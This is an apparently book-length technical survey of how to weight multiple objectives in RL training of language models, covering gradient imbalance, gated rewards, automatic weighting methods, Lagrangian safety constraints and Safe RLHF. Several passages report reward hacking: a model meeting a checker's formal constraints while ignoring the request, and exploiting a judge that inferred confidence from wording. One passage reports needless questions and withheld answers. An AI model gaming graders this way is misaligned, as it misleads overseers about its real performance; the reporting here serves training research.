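Wu, Samanta and colleagues measured gradient sizes in three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters (*Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, 2025). They trained each model with GRPO on four tasks (programming, a number puzzle, mathematics and questions about financial reports) and separately on three kinds of mathematics. Each training example was equally likely to come from any task. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the squared length of the gradient was up to 15 times larger for programming than for mathematics. In the all-mathematics run, it was up to 33 times larger for simple arithmetic than for harder problems. The arithmetic gradient was therefore up to about 5.7 (√33)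 times longer, which in effect gave arithmetic a learning rate higher by the same factor.

Wu and colleagues found that larger gradients did not always come with faster learning. If they had, the imbalance might be harmless. The researchers measured learning at several points in training by comparing the average reward just after each point with the average just before it. Programming had the largest gradients of the four tasks but one of the smallest gains. Among the three mathematics tasks, arithmetic improved least in the second half of training but still had the largest gradients.

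Sampling tasks more often when their gradients were larger lowered the average test score in five of six comparisons. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on the mathematics tasks fell from 69.7% to 66.0%. In the sixth comparison, the smaller Qwen model gained 0.9 points on the same tasks.

Within one task, larger gradients tended to go with larger advantages and more remaining improvement. Wu and colleagues use a standard optimisation result to explain why this pattern doesn't carry over to comparisons between tasks. Under certain conditions, the squared gradient divided by the distance from the best achievable loss stays between two constants. But these constants depend on the shape of the task's loss, so a gradient of the same size may indicate that much is left to learn on one task and little on another. Average advantage, reward and length also did not explain the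 gradient differences between tasks.

These results show that equal sampling doesn't produce equal influence, but they don't show that equal gradients would produce a better model. Wu and colleagues suggest adapting methods that edit the gradients directly, but they did not test a correction.

### Response length and data share

A token's weight depends on how the developer averages the loss. Standard GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length. Suppose the office agent asks for permission once in a chat of 200 tokens and once in a coding session of 8,000 tokens. If both rollouts have the same advantage, each token of the request gets 40 times as much weight in the chat as in the coding session. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) gives the loss for Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by length. With that loss, each token has the same weight, so the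 coding session as a whole has 40 times as much weight as the chat.

The same choice affects SFT, where a data share can mean a share of examples or of tokens. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports both for one stage of training Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Examples of safe responses to harmful requests, jailbreaks and similar prompts made up 1.62% of the training examples but only 0.18% of the tokens, because they were short. Multi-turn conversations made up 15.1% of the examples and 24.5% of the tokens. If a developer averages the loss over tokens, the safety data gets a ninth of the weight it would get if every example counted equally.

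In RL, prompts whose rollouts all earn the same reward waste part of an objective's share of the training data. Reflection AI used only about 3% of its RL data to train Beam to admit when it didn't know a fact. To avoid wasting that share, it tried each candidate question 16 times beforehand and discarded those where every answer earned the same reward. If half of the questions in that 3% had been uninformative, the effective share would have been about 1.5%.

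### How often the model already shows the behaviour

RL can reinforce only what the model does. If the office agent asks before deleting files in 1% of its rollouts, about 85% of groups of 16 rollouts will contain no example of asking, so a reward for asking has no effect on those groups.

Reflection AI turned this idea into an equation for predicting how RL will change a model. Let π be the share of rollouts that show some behaviour. Let g be how much more reward those rollouts earn on average than the others, measured in standard deviations within the group. Advantages average zero, so the mean advantage is g(1 − π) with the behaviour and −gπ without it. The report assumes that a behaviour's log-weight, a number that determines its probability, changes in proportion to its frequency times its mean advantage:

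- with the behaviour, by κη × π × g(1 − π) per batch;
- without it, by κη × (1 − π) × (−gπ) per batch.

Here κη is one constant for how fast the training recipe learns. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the behaviour's log-odds, L = log(π ÷ (1 − π)):

dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π)

The sign of g determines whether training makes the behaviour more or less common, and the factor π(1 − π) affects how quickly. This factor is 0.25 when π is 50% and 0.0099 when π is 1%, so with the same g, the log-odds change about 25 times faster at 50% than at 1%.

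The slow start comes from learning through samples. Lu and Jiang analyse an idealised step in which the developer adjusts the probabilities directly instead. With two possible answers, the log-odds of the higher-scoring one then rise by the same amount at every step, however rare that answer was at first.

Reflection AI applied the same reasoning to the average reward R:

dR/dt = κη × σ(R)

where σ(R) is the standard deviation of the reward within a group. For a reward of 0 or 1, this is 0.5 when half the rollouts succeed and about 0.1 when 1% do, so the reward starts to rise about five times faster in the first case. Growth slows again as nearly all the rollouts succeed and the spread disappears.

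To test the equation, Reflection AI measured the starting values from a few dozen groups of rollouts before RL began. It fitted κη to a single completed run and then predicted the gain in each component of the reward across 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler predictor based on the best result among several attempts by the starting model.

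This is good evidence that starting conditions matter, and 318 runs is a large sample. But the runs all came from one company, and predictions can correlate strongly with results and still be too high or too low. The starting score also doesn't capture everything that affects later improvement. When Reflection AI rewrote some of Beam's SFT examples to make the reasoning shorter and less formulaic, the model's initial conversation score did not change, but it then rose much faster under the same RL recipe.

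A developer can use the equation before spending money on a long run. Reflection AI forecast which bad habits RL would amplify, such as unnecessary formatting, and changed its filters and rewards to suppress them. When a desired behaviour is too rare, a developer can first teach it by SFT. Beam's starting model almost never declined to answer factual questions, so Reflection AI trained it on a set in which about two thirds of the responses were refusals to guess. This gave RL abstentions to reinforce, whereas a larger reward for abstaining would have done little while the rollouts contained almost none.

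### Gates and all-or-nothing rewards

Because of these effects, changing a weight can make almost no difference. In the mathematics experiments, brevity was much easier to learn than correctness, and models reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps. Liu and colleagues tried to favour correctness by cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, but the share of AIME answers over the length limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. It clearly rose only when they cut the weight to 0.25.

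They then gated the length reward instead of relying on weights alone. A gated reward counts only if another reward has reached a threshold, so a short answer earned the length reward only when it was also correct.

| Answer | Plain sum | Gated length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

Under the plain sum, a short wrong answer can earn as much reward as a long correct one. The gate prevents this. For a DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters, it raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% under GDPO, but the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, and the share over the limit rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. With the gate in place, lowering the weight on length steadily increased the share of answers over the limit, so the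 weight could again be used to control length.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from RL training, also recommends gating secondary rewards behind correctness. Its evidence is four failed runs with variants of GDPO, but one of them failed because it ran out of memory, not because of how the rewards were combined.

An all-or-nothing reward is stricter, giving a response 1 if it meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Reflection AI used one for prompts with many instructions, each graded against about 22 criteria on average. More responses met every criterion after this training than after training on the average score across criteria, or on a mixture of partial credit and the all-or-nothing score. Averaging has a clear weakness for the office agent: if "did not delete files without permission" is one of 20 equally weighted criteria, a rollout that violates it can still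 score 0.95.

All-or-nothing rewards may make success too rare to learn from. If a model meets each of 20 independent criteria 90% of the time, it meets all of them in 12% of its rollouts. At 80% per criterion, that falls to about 1%, and most groups of 16 rollouts would contain no success. These rewards therefore suit a model that is already fairly good at the task or has first had supervised fine-tuning on it.

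Rewards can also be multiplied. Some of Beam's training tasks required it to ask the user for missing information, and it began to ask needless questions in ordinary conversation too. Reflection AI added two graders, one for unnecessary content and one for withholding an answer, and multiplied the helpfulness reward by their scores. After that, the needless questions became less common. If a grader's score is 0.5, a reward of 0.8 falls by 0.4, while a reward of 0.2 falls by only 0.1. The penalty grows with the reward the model could gain by exploiting the helpfulness judge.

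None of these rules helps if the model can satisfy the components without doing the task. When Reflection AI rewarded instruction-following with only an automatic checker, Beam learned to meet the formal constraints while avoiding the user's request. Reflection AI then required a response to pass both the checker and a judge that checked whether it addressed the request. In another case, finer distinctions made the reward easier to exploit. An early reward for factual questions had five levels, with confident correct answers at the top, hedged answers and abstentions in between, and confident errors at the bottom. The judge inferred confidence from the wording, and the model learned to exploit this. Reflection AI replaced the scale with three outcomes: 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for an error. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model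 is more than 50% likely to be right.

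## Do automatic weighting methods beat a well-tuned fixed sum?

In supervised learning, careful comparisons have found that automatic weighting methods have little or no advantage over a fixed sum with good settings. The evidence from RL on language models is newer and more mixed. Researchers have proposed many automatic methods, which set the weights during training in response to the losses, the lengths or directions of the gradients, or the rewards. This approach seems sensible if the effect of a weight depends on reward scale, gradient size and the stage of training.

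### Weights from losses and gradient lengths

Kendall, Gal and Cipolla introduced uncertainty weighting in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (2018). The method treats each task as having some amount of noise, σᵢ, and learns it along with the model's parameters. For tasks that predict quantities, such as distances, the total loss is

L = Σ [Lᵢ ÷ (2σᵢ²) + log σᵢ]

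A larger σᵢ gives the task less weight, but the log term stops the noise estimates from growing without limit. For a given Lᵢ, the best value is σᵢ² = Lᵢ, which makes the weight 1 ÷ (2Lᵢ). A task with a loss of 2 gets a weight of 0.25, and a task with a loss of 0.1 gets a weight of 5. Halving either loss then lowers the total by the same amount, so the units no longer matter. However, the weight keeps growing as a loss approaches zero, so a task the model has nearly mastered can get the most weight.

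GradNorm, which Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues also published in 2018, works on gradient lengths. It measures the length of each weighted gradient on a layer that all the tasks share, and moves it towards a target:

target length for task i = average length × rᵢ^α

Here rᵢ is the fraction of task i's initial loss that remains, divided by the average of that fraction over all tasks. Suppose code has 80% of its initial loss left and formatting has 40%. Then r is 1.33 for code and 0.67 for formatting, so code's target length is twice formatting's when α = 1, while all targets are equal when α = 0. GradNorm adjusts the weights by gradient descent on the gaps between actual and target lengths, then rescales the weights to add up to the number of tasks.

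### Weights from gradient directions

Two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative, because a small step that lowers one loss then raises the other. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Sener and Koltun adapted to deep networks in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018), looks for a direction that lowers every loss. It finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients:

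minimise ‖Σ αᵢgᵢ‖², with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢ = 1

and takes a step against that vector. If the shortest average is zero, no small step improves every objective, and MGDA stops.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed PCGrad, which removes the conflicting part of each gradient. If g₁ and g₂ conflict, it replaces g₁ with

g₁ − (g₁·g₂ ÷ ‖g₂‖²) g₂

and does the same to g₂, using the original g₁. It then adds the results. Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are. With more than two tasks, PCGrad compares each gradient with the others in random order.

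Suppose the office agent has only two parameters, and the gradients are (5, 0) for code and (−2, 1) for file safety. Their dot product is −10, so they conflict. PCGrad calculates:

- for code, (5, 0) + (10 ÷ 5)(−2, 1) = (1, 2);
- for file safety, (−2, 1) + (10 ÷ 25)(5, 0) = (0, 1);
- for the combined gradient, (1, 2) + (0, 1) = (1, 3).

The table compares this with the other methods. The last two columns show how much each loss falls after a very small step, divided by the learning rate.

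| Method | Weight on code | Weight on file safety | Combined gradient | Fall in code loss | Fall in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 1 | (3, 1) | 15 | −5 |
| GradNorm, α = 0 | 0.62 | 1.38 | (0.33, 1.38) | 1.63 | 0.73 |
| MGDA | 0.3 | 0.7 | (0.1, 0.7) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PCGrad | 1.4 | 3 | (1, 3) | 5 | 1 |

The plain sum makes the agent less safe, while the other three methods improve both objectives. But the table shows that PCGrad's projection just changes the weights, since (1, 3) is 1.4 times the code gradient plus 3 times the safety gradient. All three methods give code between 30% and 32% of the total weight, and a fixed sum with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 would take the same step as MGDA. The automatic methods can therefore beat a well-chosen fixed sum only if the best weights change substantially during training.

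A small enough step along the plain sum lowers the total loss even when gradients conflict. Yu and colleagues argued that conflict does damage when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss curves sharply, because a step then gains less on the dominant task, and loses more on the other, than expected from the gradients. They reported an improvement of more than 30 percentage points in multi-task RL with PCGrad. Their proof for convex losses covers two tasks, and under it PCGrad can still get stuck where the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and that the random order matters a lot in practice, which suggests that removing the conflicting part may not always be the right idea.

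### The 2022 critiques

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, compared these methods with tuned fixed weights. They trained models to translate English into pairs of languages, and kept the models small (120 million parameters) so that the languages would compete for capacity. For each pair they trained 54 models, one for every combination of nine data shares (10% to 90%) and six learning rates. They gave MGDA, GradNorm, PCGrad and two other methods the same number of training steps and the same choice of learning rates.

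For French and Chinese, every automatic method landed on the same front as the fixed weights. In most runs, the methods' weights hardly changed during training, so the methods behaved much like fixed sums.

French and Romanian were a harder test because there were 41 million French examples and only 0.6 million Romanian ones. A fixed split of about 30/70 gave the best test results on both languages. The automatic methods produced nearly equal weights and did clearly worse. Those weights gave good compromises on the training data, but the Romanian data was so scarce that the training loss poorly predicted performance on new sentences.

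Xin and colleagues then asked why earlier papers had reported large gains. On CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 attributes to predict, five papers reported average error rates for MGDA ranging from 8.25% to 10.82%. In their own tests, MGDA scored 9.53%, PCGrad 9.35% and the fixed sum 9.23%. In the translation experiments, trying three learning rates instead of a finer grid added six to seven times as much variation as rerunning the best setting with new random seeds. A new method can therefore appear better only because its inventors tuned the baseline less.

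Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, 2022) went further by giving every loss a weight of 1, with no tuning, and using standard techniques against overfitting. No automatic method consistently beat this plain sum on three image datasets or in RL on sets of 10 and 50 simulated robot tasks, although PCGrad's average was slightly higher on the set of 50.

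The RL result contradicts the gain that Yu and colleagues reported. Kurin and colleagues think the earlier baseline was weak because it did not normalise rewards, which would be the scale problem that PopArt addresses. They suggest that PCGrad may help by evening out differences in scale, and expect PopArt to have a similar effect with less computation.

Kurin and colleagues also suggest a partial reason why automatic methods succeeded elsewhere. MGDA can stop wherever two gradients point in opposite directions, even if the total loss could fall much further, and stopping short can reduce overfitting. When they trained on CelebA without the other protections against overfitting, the plain sum overfitted sooner than the automatic methods but performed about as well with early stopping.

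The two critiques differ on whether the fixed weights need tuning. On CityScapes, a set of street scenes, the loss for labelling objects is about ten times larger than the loss for estimating depth. Kurin and colleagues found that equal weights were good enough there, while Xin and colleagues found that most of the best compromises gave the labelling loss less than 20% of the weight. The two teams used different selection rules, and Kurin and colleagues sometimes picked a different checkpoint for each metric. This hides some of the trade-off, because a developer who deploys a single model must use one checkpoint for every metric.

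### What fixed sums cannot reach

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) replied in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that some good compromises can't be reached with any fixed weights. Xin and colleagues had cited a theorem that fixed sums can reach the whole Pareto front, but the theorem applies only to convex losses, and neural network losses aren't convex.

Hu and colleagues studied a simple network in which k tasks share one linear layer and each has its own output. If the shared layer has at least k units, every task can reach its best possible loss at once, so the front is a single point. With fewer units, improving one task can worsen another. For a shared layer with one unit, they proved that the achievable results form 2^(k−1) curved surfaces. Where these surfaces meet, there can be a valley containing a balanced compromise, like policy B in the earlier example, that no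 fixed weights select.

They also derived a test for when this happens. Fixed sums reach the whole front if the signs of some tasks' best predictions can be flipped so that no two tasks are negatively correlated. Flipping is allowed because each task's output can multiply the shared unit by a negative number. Otherwise, under mild technical assumptions, fixed sums miss part of the front. For example, this happens if one task is positively correlated with two others that are negatively correlated with each other. With randomly chosen tasks, the chance of passing the test falls very quickly as the number of tasks grows.

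To check the theory, Hu and colleagues trained a one-unit network to predict the torque of three parts of a robot arm. They fitted 100,000 fixed sums with random weights. Most solutions did well on only one or two tasks, and none fell in a large region in the middle of the front. MGDA and a faster version of it each found a balanced solution there.

This proves that a fixed sum can fail, but not that it usually does. The proofs cover only linear networks at two extremes of width, and Hu and colleagues say they don't dispute the findings of Xin and colleagues. Hu and colleagues also prove that choosing randomly between two networks removes the problem, as mixing policies A and C did earlier. A language model has far more capacity than a one-unit network, but its objectives can also conflict in ways that more capacity doesn't fix. Each task in Hu and colleagues' network has its own output,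 while the office agent has to give one answer, which can't be both short and long.

### Gradient surgery on language models

Xin and colleagues left open whether their result holds in RL. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, applied PCGrad to language models trained by RL on mathematics and chat. They found that the gradients for the two domains often conflicted, more in some parts of the network than in others.

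The dot product of two gradients is the sum of the dot products for each part of the network. Suppose it is −10 in one attention layer and +4 in the rest of the network. The total is −6, so PCGrad changes the gradient everywhere, including where the domains' gradients agree. If the rest of the network contributes +12 instead, the total is +2 and PCGrad leaves the conflict in the attention layer unchanged. Modular Gradient Surgery (MGS) applies the projection separately within each module, such as one layer's attention block, so it changes only the attention layer's gradient in both cases.

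Cai and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for two passes over each domain's data. They later added instruction-following as a third domain. The table gives average scores over 11 benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen, 2 domains | Llama, 2 domains | Qwen, 3 domains | Llama, 3 domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, mathematics then chat | 39.7 | 27.9 | – | – |
| Sequential, chat then mathematics | 42.0 | 21.5 | – | – |
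| Plain joint RL | 40.4 | 25.9 | 44.6 | 27.3 |
| Joint, PCGrad on the whole model | 44.2 | 30.1 | 43.0 | 30.3 |
| Joint, MGS | 44.9 | 30.2 | 45.0 | 32.6 |

MGS has the highest average in every column. Qwen was also trained on two three-stage sequences that ended with instruction-following, which averaged 40.3 and 20.2. The advantage of MGS over plain joint training varies a lot. With Qwen, it was 4.5 points for two domains and only 0.4 for three.

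About 3 points of the 4.5-point gain also came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers with GPT-4's. The score there rose from 26.2 to 59.3, while the mathematics average rose only from 58.9 to 60.0. With two domains, splitting the projection by module added 0.7 points for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama compared with ordinary PCGrad. Cai and colleagues don't report how much the averages vary between training runs.

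The baseline was also weaker than a well-tuned fixed sum. Plain joint training used equal shares of mathematics and chat. Cai and colleagues also tried 10% and 90% mathematics, and even at 90% the model did worse on mathematics than one trained on mathematics alone. Changing the shares therefore doesn't remove the interference, but they tried only three mixes, while Xin and colleagues searched nine shares and six learning rates. A better fixed weighting might still match MGS.

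### When rewards conflict but gradients don't

Lu and Jiang ran a broader comparison in their mathematics experiments, where the objectives were accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They trained each of three small language models with ten methods: an equal-weight sum, their own method and eight others, including MGDA and GradNorm. They said a run had interference if one objective fell clearly from its peak while another was still improving. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that fell.

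The results depended more on the model than on the method. On the two Qwen2.5 models, 18 of the 20 runs showed interference. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the equal-weight sum showed interference, so most of the automatic methods beat an untuned sum on that model. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, MGDA did worst, with accuracy ending 0.42 below its peak, compared with 0.14 for equal weights.

Unstable RL might explain part of the fall in accuracy. To check, Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on accuracy alone. Its final accuracy was 0.535, compared with 0.359 when it trained on all three objectives. Yet the gradients for the three objectives rarely conflicted. Their cosine similarities were mostly zero or positive, so a method like PCGrad would have had little conflict to remove.

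Lu and Jiang's covariance rule from earlier offers another explanation. For a weighted sum with weights λ, it puts the change in objective m after one small step at approximately

η × Σⱼ λⱼ Cov(rₘ, rⱼ)

where r is the reward. Suppose the office agent finishes 20% of its jobs, so the variance of the task reward is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Half of its rollouts are brief, but none of those finish the job, which gives a covariance of 0 − 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.10. Half are correctly formatted, including a tenth of the successful ones, which gives 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08. With equal weights, the sum is

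(0.16 − 0.10 − 0.08) ÷ 3 = −0.007

so training makes the agent finish fewer jobs. The weighted total still rises, because its own change is η times its variance, which can't be negative. If the developer raises the weight on finishing jobs to 0.5 and cuts the others to 0.25, the sum becomes 0.08 − 0.045 = +0.035, and the agent finishes more jobs.

Lu and Jiang's reweighting method, COVER, does this automatically:

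1. For each prompt, it calculates the covariance between each objective's reward and the advantage that training actually applies.
2. It averages the result over the batch and smooths it over time.
3. If the smoothed covariance is below a target, it multiplies that objective's weight by exp(ρ × shortfall), where ρ is a learning rate for the weights.

COVER never lowers a weight directly, but an objective's share falls when another weight rises. With ρ = 0.1 and a constant shortfall of 0.1, a weight grows by 1% per step and doubles in about 70 steps.

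On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, COVER with an accuracy target of 0.40 raised the final score from 0.358 to 0.435, averaged over three runs. Conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. By then, COVER had increased accuracy's share of the total weight from 33% to 74%. The fixed sum in this comparison kept all three weights equal, so the result doesn't show whether a fixed accuracy weight such as 60% would have worked as well.

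Lu and Jiang did test other fixed weights on IFEval, a set of prompts with checkable instructions. The objectives were instruction following, helpfulness (measured by length, up to 150 words) and conciseness.

| Method | Helpfulness | Instructions | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| COVER's average weights, held fixed | 0.764 | 0.676 | 0.863 |
| 55% fixed weight on helpfulness | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 |
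| COVER | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.890 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | 0.000 | 0.241 | 1.000 |

The model trained with COVER followed instructions slightly better than one trained with COVER's average weights held fixed, which suggests that the timing of the weight changes may matter. But its lead over equal weights was 0.021, smaller than the standard deviation of 0.039 between equal-weight runs. The model trained with MGDA maximised the easy length reward but followed far fewer instructions, which shows the danger of letting an algorithm choose the compromise. The model trained with the Tchebycheff method ended up giving one-token answers.

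COVER also has its own settings to tune. On a model with 7 billion parameters, only a target of 0.10 reliably reduced the fall in accuracy and kept the final score above that of equal weights. And it can't help when an objective's score collapses quickly. In a summarisation test, the score for covering the source material fell from about 0.24 to 0.05 with or without COVER.

A low covariance can also mean that an objective has almost no room to improve. In a safety test, the harmlessness score was 0.999 before training and stayed there, but COVER still increased the weight on harmlessness at every step, from 0.33 to 2.25. This did no visible damage because the reward hardly varied. However, the weight would have misled a developer who used it to judge how much attention safety needed.

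### The cost of choosing weights automatically

Uncertainty weighting adds one learned number per task, and COVER reuses rewards that training has already computed, so both add almost no computation per step. Methods that compare gradients need a separate gradient for each objective. If every example has a label for every task, this can require one backward pass (the calculation that produces a gradient) per objective. On CelebA's 40 attributes, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum. On the 50 robot tasks, a plain-sum run took about 15 hours, while PCGrad and MGDA took more than a week.

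The method needs less computation when there are few domains and each example belongs to only one, because training can then sort the examples by domain and process each example once. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, applying the projection took about 163 seconds of a 30-hour run. The method must still store a full gradient for each domain, though training can spread these gradients across many processors. The saving doesn't apply when several rewards, such as accuracy and brevity, score the same rollout.

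A fixed sum has no such overhead, but someone has to find the weights. In increments of 10%, there are nine combinations to try with two objectives, 36 with three, and 84 with four. In the translation experiments, MGDA ran at 4.81 training steps per second and the fixed sum at 11.52, so one MGDA run took as long as 2.4 fixed-sum runs. Trying six learning rates with MGDA would therefore take as long as about 14 fixed-sum runs, compared with 54 runs to try all nine fixed weightings at each learning rate.

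MGDA takes less compute than the search if the developer will accept whatever compromise MGDA finds. The search produces nine compromises, so the developer can choose how much task success to give up for safety. Xin and colleagues also found that the time MGDA spends on each step is better used to train a larger model. A fixed-sum model with four times as many layers still trained slightly faster than the small model did with MGDA, and was better at both languages.

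## Should safety be a term in the sum or a limit to be met?

A search over fixed weights leaves the developer with several finished models, and the developer picks the one with a tolerable harm rate. A constraint reverses the order: the developer states the tolerable rate first, and training has to find the weight that produces it. For the office agent, the two targets are

- as a term in the sum, maximise task reward − λ × harm;
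- as a limit, maximise task reward subject to harm ≤ d.

The harm rate is the share of rollouts with an unpermitted action. A developer who fixes the safety weight λ learns the harm rate only after training, while one who fixes the harm limit d learns afterwards how much the limit reduced task reward.

If the front has no dents, every limit corresponds to some λ, so training with a fixed λ and training to a limit can lead to the same model. But if the developer multiplies the task reward by 10, training with the same λ makes the agent much less safe, while a 5% limit stays at 5% and λ has to rise tenfold to enforce it. The two methods also differ when the agent is already within the limit. If its harm rate is 1%, training with a fixed λ of 2 would still sacrifice up to two percentage points of task success to remove that last point of harm, while training to a 5% limit would not.

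### The constrained Markov decision process

RL researchers describe a task as a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. For a policy π, the two quantities that matter are

J(π) = expected value of Σ γᵗ × (reward at step t)

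Jᵢ(π) = expected value of Σ γᵗ × (cost i at step t)

where γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that can make later steps count less. A policy is feasible if Jᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every cost i. The goal is the feasible policy with the highest J(π).

For the office agent, the state is the conversation plus the files, and an action is a message or a command. The cost is 1 when the agent deletes something without permission and 0 otherwise. If γ is 1 and the rollout ends at the first such deletion, the expected cost is the share of rollouts that contain one.

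### From a limit to a moving weight

Write R(θ) for the average task reward of a model with parameters θ, and H(θ) for its average harm. The Lagrangian combines them:

L(θ, λ) = R(θ) − λ(H(θ) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Suppose an opponent chooses λ to make L as small as possible. If harm is above the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ. If harm is below the limit, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves L = R. Maximising L against this opponent therefore means finding the model with the highest task reward among those that meet the limit, which is the constrained problem again.

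Training turns the contest into two alternating updates. The gradient of L with respect to θ is ∇R − λ∇H, because d is a constant. The derivative with respect to λ is d − H. The model moves up its gradient and λ moves down:

θ ← θ + η(∇R − λ∇H)

λ ← max(0, λ + α(H − d))

The first update is ordinary RL on a weighted sum, using the current value of the Lagrange multiplier λ. The second raises or lowers λ in proportion to how far harm is from the limit. Suppose the limit is d = 0.05, the step size is α = 5, λ starts at 1, and harm in the next three batches is 0.15, 0.08 and 0.03.

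| Measured harm | Gap (H − d) | Change in λ | New λ | Harm's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.10 | +0.50 | 1.50 | 60% |
| 0.08 | 0.03 | +0.15 | 1.65 | 62% |
| 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.10 | 1.55 | 61% |

The last column is λ ÷ (1 + λ), which is the weight w from the earlier examples.

### Why the multiplier oscillates

In the table, λ is still rising when harm is only slightly above the limit, and it peaks well after harm does. This is because λ equals its starting value plus α times the sum of all past gaps, so it stays high until enough batches under the limit have cancelled the earlier excess. If harm stayed at 0.03, λ would need six more updates to get back to 1. Meanwhile, training would keep pushing harm further down than the limit requires, which would hurt task performance. Eventually λ would fall too low, harm would rise above 0.05, and the cycle would start again.

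Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, show that the cycle can even grow. In the simplest two-player problem, where each player's gradient depends only on the other's position, every pair of simultaneous updates multiplies the distance from the solution by

√(1 + α²σ²)

where σ measures how strongly each player's gradient responds to the other. This is always more than 1. With ασ = 0.1, the distance grows by only 0.5% per step, but after 1,000 steps it is about 145 times larger. In problems with the right shape, the average over all the steps still approaches the solution. That is little comfort to a developer, who deploys the last model and not the average.

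Policies A, B and C from the earlier example have harm rates of 0.40, 0.24 and 0.05, so a limit of 0.25 selects B, which no fixed weight could. But the Lagrangian is a weighted sum at every moment of training, so B never scores highest on it either. If these three are the only options, λ oscillates around 1.14 and training alternates between A and C. The average harm over the run can be exactly 0.25, yet the final model is either A, which exceeds the limit, or C, whose job completion rate is 18 points lower than B's.

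The optimistic primal-dual method reduces the cycling by anticipating the next gradient. In their experiments, Li, Ju and Shroff replaced the current gap in the λ update with

2 × current gap − previous gap

and applied it to the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive. The effect is easiest to see in the plain version of the update. With the same three harm readings, λ would go from 1.5 to 1.3 at the second reading and to 0.95 at the third. It starts falling while harm is still above the limit, because harm is dropping quickly.

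The paper proves that the final policy converges to the best policy that meets the limits, with a bound on the remaining distance that shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The proof assumes that the policy can assign any probability to any response, that some policy meets every limit with room to spare, that rewards are bounded, and that the reference model gives every response a positive probability. For a model with parameters, such as a neural network, the proof needs further assumptions and shows only that the final policy ends up near the best one, within a distance that depends on the errors in each update.

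Li, Ju and Shroff also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Alpaca-7B, with both methods. The optimistic version ended with higher scores for helpfulness and safety. However, they deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the ordinary method unstable, so the test shows that the optimistic version tolerates bad settings better, but not that it has an advantage when the settings are good.

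### Safe RLHF

The first major use of a Lagrange multiplier on a language model came from Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer and then scores the rollouts. (An overlapping team had already tried the approach on a smaller scale in *BeaverTails* (2023).)

Dai and colleagues asked annotators to rank answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The annotators also labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or financial crime. Separating the questions made the judgements more consistent. Annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

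These rankings were used to train a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. The cost model was also trained on the safety labels, to score harmful answers above zero and safe ones below. Without that fixed zero point, a limit on the cost score would have no clear meaning.

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a cost of at most zero for every answer to every prompt. RL can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. Over the three rounds, the share of answers to their test prompts that human annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model more helpful than the original Alpaca-7B by 364 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which usually corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons.

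These gains can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round also brought new human labels, and from the second round the researchers added prompts that had succeeded against the previous model. A comparison with seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100, better isolates the multiplier's effect. Very low and very high penalties sacrificed one objective for the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. However, seven values over such a wide range make a coarse search, and the earlier comparisons of weighting methods showed that a fixed sum can easily look bad when it is only lightly tuned.

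### SafeVLA

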